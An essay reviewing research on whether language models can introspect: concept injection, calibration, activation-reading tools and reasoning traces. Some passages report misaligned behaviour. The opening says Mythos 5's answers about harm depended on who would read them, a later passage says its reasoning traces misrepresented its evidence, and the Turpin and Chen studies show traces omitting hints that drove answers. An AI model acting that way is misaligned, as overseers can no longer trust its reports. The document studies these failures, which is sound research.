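Mythos 5's answers about possible harm depended on who would read them, so they are poor evidence about the state they describe. McCarthy wanted robots' statements about themselves to be observations, and in 1995 he listed what they should observe, from the state of their power supply to their intentions and the origins of their beliefs. A language model will discuss every item on that list if asked, but researchers have to find out whether its statements come from the states they describe or from another source, such as human self-descriptions in its training data.

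### Self-descriptions learned from text

In McCarthy's design, a robot stores the sentence "I do not know Anna's room number" after a search or a proof, and then uses it as a premise. A language model may produce the same words because people often wrote "I don't know" after similar questions, or because its developers' raters preferred modest answers, so a reader can't tell from the sentence alone which process produced it.

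Even a true self-description may come from training rather than introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, because its developers trained it to do so and not because it inspected its own architecture. In 2025 Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimate the size of the sum while others work out its last digit, and together they arrive at 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it instead described the method schools teach, which is to add the units, carry the one and add the tens.

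A model can use a sentence about itself as a premise even if the sentence doesn't report an observation. Once it has written "I don't know the room number", it reads those words at every later step, and it may consult a staff directory if it has access to one. The sentence is then explicit self-knowledge, but it may have no better basis than EPILOG's false claim that it could solve transportation problems.

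### Privileged access

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* defines introspection as the process by which someone forms beliefs about her own mental states, and notes that she typically need not watch her own behaviour to do so. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger as an example. You know whether you are hungry without consulting evidence, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a measurement. Philosophers call this special position privileged access. The paper proposes a strict version for language models, in which a model has privileged access to a fact if it can reliably recover that fact because its internal states encode it, and someone who sees only the model's input and output texts cannot.

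In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether language models can introspect. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as a property of its answer to a question, and a second model to make the same predictions about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, and they concluded that it was using information about itself that the second model lacked.

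A model that reports a property of its own answer may simply have worked out the answer internally and read off the property. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that this would give the model privileged access without any representation of its own mental states, much as someone can find out how they would answer a riddle by answering it. McCarthy had described the same method in 1979, when he considered a program that predicts its reactions by simulating itself.

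Siyuan Song and colleagues offered another explanation in 2025, that a model predicts other models better the more they resemble it, and so predicts itself best. They asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and compared the judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. If a model consulted its own knowledge of the language, its judgements should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models largely accounted for the apparent advantage. Lindsey thinks that models do have special access to the abstractions they have learned, but he agrees that such results do not show that models are aware of their own processing.

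Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan defended a more modest standard, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state causes the report. Their example was temperature, a setting of the program that picks a model's tokens. At a low temperature the program nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a high one it often picks unlikely ones. A model could correctly identify its temperature after writing a sentence, which they regarded as a minimal case of introspection.

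The program applies the temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the only evidence of the setting is in the words the model produces. When Song and colleagues asked a model for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting, and when they asked for a factual one, it generally reported a low temperature. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could also infer the temperature, and the first model was no more accurate. Song and colleagues proposed that a report should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could work out with the same amount of computation or less. A model estimating its temperature does not meet this standard, because it relies on text that another model can also read. A robot with a voltmeter on its battery, by contrast, observes something that its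 conversation does not reveal.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues came closer to McCarthy's requirement that a robot observe how it reached its conclusions. In 2025 they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each choosing one kind of thing, such as condos, refrigerators or holidays. Each person's choices depended on five attributes of the options, with random weights between −100 and 100. The training data included 5,000 choices based on these weights, but not the weights themselves.

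In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement. The original models, without this training, gave answers almost unrelated to the weights, so the trained models could not have inferred the weights from common sense. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations for new kinds of choice rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

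Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but it doesn't rule out a possibility that Plunkett and his co-authors raised themselves, that the models answered from a stored fact about their preferences. A vegetarian, for example, knows that he doesn't eat meat without examining how he chose today's lunch. The models' access is also privileged only compared with that of someone who sees a single conversation. An outsider who collected many of their choices could calculate the weights behind those choices, which is how the researchers measured them.

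### Injected concepts

Lindsey tested whether a model would notice a known state that he had put into it. He obtained a representation of "dust", for example, by recording the model's activations when a user asked it to talk about dust and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then added this representation to the model's activations during another conversation. In the prompt, he explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" this way, and asked the model whether it detected one and what it was about.

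He counts a self-report as introspective if it meets four conditions. First, it must be accurate. Second, it must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The learned sentence "I am a transformer" fails this condition. Third, the influence must stay inside the network, which excludes a model that infers its state by reading its own output. Fourth, the model must represent that it is in the state before reporting it. A model with a strong tendency to say "love" might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" without having recognised that tendency.

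Asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought makes this kind of accident less likely, because a tendency to say "dust" does not by itself make the model answer "yes". Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept and then identified the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when he used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections also did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose usual answer was no, so they had not simply made it more likely to say yes to any question. In another version, the prompt told the model that it could name any concept if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the injected concept without claiming a detection, but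 the detection rate was still 18 per cent.

Most trials failed. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept influenced the answer even though the model denied detecting it. In successful trials, the model often added that the thought felt intense or seemed to come from outside, but Lindsey warns that it may have made up such details. He also acknowledges that he did not demonstrate the fourth condition directly.

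In another experiment, Lindsey tested how a model judges whether it intended something it said. He showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but wrote the model's reply himself, for example "bread" after an unrelated sentence. He then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. If he injected the concept of bread into its activations for the earlier sentence, it became more likely to accept the word as intentional, and it invented a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the concept only after the reply had no such effect.

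The model's answer therefore depended on its own earlier state as well as on whether the word suited the sentence. But the answer was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. A report about an intention can depend on the right internal state and still be wrong about what the model did.

### Detecting an anomaly

In the main experiment, the model's activations were unusual on exactly the trials in which Lindsey had altered them. Singh and colleagues argue that a model could therefore have done just as well by detecting that something was odd, without detecting interference with its own states. To separate these abilities, they added trials that left the activations unaltered but began with a prompt insisting that the model was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi. Only Anthropic can alter Claude's activations, so they used models with downloadable weights.

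When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between "injected" and "not injected", it reported an injection in 11 per cent of trials with a real one and in 49 per cent of those with an insistent prompt. The researchers then allowed a third answer, that somebody had manipulated the prompt. In one version of this test, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
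|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama reported an injected thought more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt, so its answers contained some information about which had happened. But after an injection, it reported a manipulated prompt almost as often as an injected thought. It also missed most of the manipulated prompts, although they were visible to it and detecting them required no introspection. Llama may therefore have failed partly because it handled the task badly, which makes the result weaker evidence about Claude. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success in a test with two answers does not show that models can introspect.

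Singh and colleagues make a stronger case against an earlier result. Li Ji-An and colleagues derived labels for sentences from a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label more. They took its success as evidence that it could monitor its own states. The sentences described good and bad deeds, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her, and a model could predict many of the labels just from whether the deed was good or bad. When Singh and colleagues defined a new set of labels unrelated to morality, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label. For labels of another type, a simple classifier that received only representations of the input words did as well as the model.

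Singh and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply even if a model detected injections perfectly. Suppose that injections make activations larger, and that large activations make the sentence "my activations were altered" more likely. The report would be accurate and would depend on the model's state, but they see no more reason to call this introspection than to say that the bending metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature. They require a second-order state, one that represents something about another of the model's states. Evidence for such a state would include the model using it, for example to hedge its answers.

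McCarthy required less of the mechanism. In his 2004 notes on self-awareness, he wrote that, for the present, he did not think self-observation needed a special one. A simple sensor that puts "My battery is low" into a robot's memory would meet his requirements if the robot could reason with the sentence. Like Singh and colleagues, he thought it mattered what the system did with the information.

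Other researchers have studied the mechanisms inside models that produce introspective reports. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where in a text the model locates it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models to report signals in their own activations, and finds that components that detect anomalies also contribute to these reports. Both results support the view that a model's internal states causally affect its reports, but it is less clear how much information about those states reaches the reports. Lederman and Mahowald argued in 2026 that models can detect that something has happened but cannot reliably identify the injected concept, and often guess a common word.

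### Changing one's own state

McCarthy called action the companion of observation and wanted robots to perform mental actions, such as dropping an intention or postponing a goal. Lindsey tested a simple mental action by telling models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The models' activations represented aquariums more strongly when he told them to think about aquariums, but usually still represented aquariums to some extent when he told them not to. However, the prompt named aquariums, so the models could follow the instruction without observing their own states.

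Aoki and colleagues removed this clue by adapting neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score that a computer calculates from it. They had four models repeat a fixed sentence 50 times and try to maximise the score, from 0 to 100, that each repetition received. They did not tell the model that a probe calculated the score from its activations, for example from how positive a sentiment they represented. In some sessions positive activations received high scores, in others negative ones did, and in the rest the scores were random. Because the words never changed, a model could improve its score only by changing its internal state.

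In the sessions on sentiment, the activations became more positive however the researchers awarded the scores, even when they did so at random. Of the 120 combinations of model, layer, subject and measure, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction by the last turn, but every effect was small. More than half of the significant results came from the sentiment sessions. Aoki and colleagues note that failure on their test does not prove that a model lacks the ability. Failure also leaves open what models can observe, since people can notice that they are hungry without being able to stop feeling hungry.

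### Knowing that one does not know

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it rates as 70 per cent likely are right. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that the probabilities large models gave to multiple-choice answers were reasonably well calibrated if the options were in a suitable format. The team also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. That year Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to express its uncertainty in words, and its statements stayed moderately well calibrated on new kinds of question.

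Later models can better estimate their chances of answering correctly by reasoning first. Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared models that reason at length with similar models that do not, and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. A reasoning model writes down alternatives and abandoned attempts, and can then judge from this text how hard the question was. This judgement does not meet Lindsey's condition that the influence stay inside the network, but it is close to Schubert's procedure ASK, in which "I don't know" means that a limited search has found no answer.

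How often a model says "I don't know" also depends on what its developers reward. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, which makes guessing the better strategy. On one set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions and got 75 per cent wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong. Both answered a little under a quarter correctly, so a model that rarely says "I don't know" may know as much as one that says it often.

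Researchers have found part of the mechanism behind such answers. In the study that traced addition, Lindsey and his colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to decline questions about people by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features that suppress this default. An invented name, Michael Batkin, does not activate them, so the model answers that it doesn't know which sport he plays. When the researchers activated the features artificially, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

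The mechanism that recognizes familiar names appears to be separate from those that retrieve facts about the person. Lindsey concludes that a model can answer questions about its own knowledge without introspecting on its activations. People similarly judge how well they will remember something by how familiar it seems. Relying on familiarity fails when a name is familiar but the relevant fact is missing, because the model may then invent one. McCarthy's proof by relative consistency, by contrast, depended on everything the robot believed about telephones. A correct "I don't know" may also involve no privileged access, since an outsider could guess that a model knows little about an obscure person.

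### Reasoning traces as a journal

Many models reason in text before answering. This text, called a reasoning trace, resembles the journal that McCarthy wanted a robot to keep. It is also part of the reasoning, because the model uses it as input for what it writes next, and Smolin and Wilder found that it influences the probabilities the model gives afterwards.

A model's written reasoning can leave out influences on its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers biased by this or a similar trick, and only one mentioned the trick.

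Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but in 2026 the reasoning traces of Mythos 5 also misrepresented its evidence when they described its surroundings as simulated.

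Reason maintenance systems kept accurate records but could not reason about them. A language model can reason about its trace, but the trace may omit what decided the answer. If a user asks why it chose (A), the model can reread its argument for (A) and repeat it without intending to deceive, because the trace doesn't mention the pattern in the sample questions that led it to that answer. An engineer could find the pattern by changing those questions and running the model again.

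### Reading the machine's memory

McCarthy expected introspection to be easier for programs than for people because a program can read all of its own memory. Researchers have this access to a language model, but the network itself has no instruction for fetching and examining one of its activations. Its later layers receive the results of earlier ones, but this happens in every task. As Singh and colleagues observe, nobody thinks a model is introspecting when it classifies the sentiment of a text, even though it uses its internal states.

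*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives an example of a state that researchers can read but the model does not report. The paper calls it a pain state, a condition of the model's activations that changed its behaviour. Researchers could still decode the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. But none of the ways they asked about it produced more reports than matched controls did, except in one case, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

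Other researchers have built tools that let a model read activations. One method, Patchscopes, copies an activation from one conversation into another, replacing a word in a request such as "tell me more about x". The model's reply indicates what the activation represents. Another method trains a model as an "activation oracle", which answers questions about activations in ordinary language. Belinda Li and colleagues found in 2025 that models could learn to explain their own internal workings better than other models could explain them. Singh and colleagues reply that this advantage follows from the architecture, since a model already works with activations in its own format, while another model must first learn to translate them. Their reply does not refute McCarthy's claim, because he was concerned with what a program could read and did not require a special form of awareness.

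Establishing that the descriptions are accurate is harder. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that privileged access is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. They also report that a system can pass standard tests of these tools without any access to the internals of the model it describes. A fluent account of an activation may therefore be a good guess from the surrounding text.

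Training can make self-reports much more reliable. A Qwen model that Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained to detect injections caught 95.5 per cent of them with no false alarms. Opus 4.1, which Lindsey had not trained for the task, detected about 20 per cent. The improvement is weak evidence that language models already introspect, because the training may have installed a detector for this one purpose. McCarthy's programme allowed for such detectors, since he expected designers to decide what a robot should observe and to build in the means of observing it.

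*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites a concern of Morris and Plunkett that a model can report an internal state accurately without the report depending on that state. For example, a robot that always announced a full battery would be right whenever the battery was full. To discover the fault, its designer would have to run the battery down and see whether the announcement changed.
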